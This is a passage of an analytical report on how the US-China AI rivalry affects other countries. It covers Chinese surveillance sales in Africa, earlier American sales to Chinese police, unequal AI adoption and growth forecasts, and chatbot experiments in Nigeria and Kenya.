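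Researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese facial recognition and car-tracking systems, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). They put spending at $470 million in Nigeria, $456 million in Mauritius and $219 million in Kenya, according to CMS, an international law firm. That is about $2 per person in Nigeria and more than $350 per person in Mauritius. Chinese banks finance much of the equipment through soft loans that require the borrower to buy from suppliers such as Huawei and Hikvision.

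The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduce crime. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that cameras in Mozambique have gone up where the political opposition is concentrated. That is worrying, but opposition parties are often strongest in cities, and a government that only wanted to fight crime would put cameras there too.

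China's surveillance industry grew out of foreign technology. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, Kang (2025) used leaked emails, government documents and thousands of procurement records to trace billions of dollars of American sales to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies. IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on the main policing system. German, Japanese and South Korean companies also sold technology, but American companies were by far the largest suppliers. IBM and the other companies that replied said they had complied with the law. Sales slowed considerably from 2019, after outrage and sanctions over the detention of Uyghurs. American companies had helped create a competitor that now sells similar systems abroad.

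### Do the gains go mainly to the leading countries?

Most of the profits from selling AI models and chips go to a few countries, above all the United States. The benefits of using AI could spread much more widely, but so far people in richer countries also use it more. According to Microsoft, 22.9% of working-age people in the global North used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 13.1% elsewhere. By the second half, the gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but people in the North were still about 1.75 times as likely to use AI. Whether inequality grew therefore depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio.

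Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Richer countries have more office work that AI can help with, better infrastructure and easier access to the technology. This model-based forecast could underestimate the gains in poor countries if cheap AI provides expertise they lack, such as specialist medical knowledge.

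Experiments in Africa partly support both views. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank randomly offered secondary school students six weeks of after-school lessons with a free chatbot. The students' test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short course. However, the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers and the added study time.

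In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no average effect on business performance. Businesses that were already doing well improved by around 15%, while struggling ones did around 8% worse, perhaps because their owners asked for help with harder problems. Access to a good model is therefore not enough to help every business, and AI may widen gaps within poor countries as well as between rich and poor ones.

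### Which effects need a national rivalry?

AI prices seem able to fall without a rivalry between countries. Chinese companies undercut each other in 2024, American companies gave away subscriptions in India, and technical progress lowered costs everywhere. National rivalry probably contributes too, because the Chinese government subsidises its developers and encourages them to release open weights. Without Chinese models, companies such as Airbnb would have fewer good models to download and adapt, at least until an American or European developer filled the gap.

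Some limits on access come directly from the rivalry, including the American chip rule of November 2026, which also restricts data centres in Malaysia and Thailand, and the proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Both measures may be justified, but they reduce the choices of people who have no part in the dispute. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists how to get other countries to adopt American AI among Washington's main unanswered questions, and these restrictions could make that harder.

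Competition between countries only partly explains the spread of surveillance technology. A government that fears its own citizens would want cameras even without this competition, and German and American companies have sold them without any national plan to export repression. But cheap loans from state banks are a political choice, and they can let a country buy a system it would not otherwise have bought. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether China subsidises sales to autocracies as part of its foreign policy, but they found that countries which receive more Chinese aid are not more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, which is some evidence against the idea.

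AI use would probably be unequal even without any rivalry, because it follows older inequalities in income, electricity, schooling and internet access. Competition for influence could reduce this inequality if the United States and China offered poorer countries cheap models and computing power, or increase it if they made access depend on taking sides.
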